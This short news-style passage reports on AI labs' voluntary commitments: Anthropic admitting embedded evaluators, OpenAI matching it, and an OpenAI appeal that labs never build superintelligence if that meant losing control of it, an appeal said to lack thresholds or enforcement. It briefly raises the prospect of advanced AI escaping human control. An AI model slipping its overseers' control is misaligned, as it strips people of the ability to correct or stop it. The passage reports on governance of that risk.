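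Companies sometimes copy one another's commitments. After Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, OpenAI asked every frontier lab to promise never to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if doing so meant losing control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the appeal contained no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.
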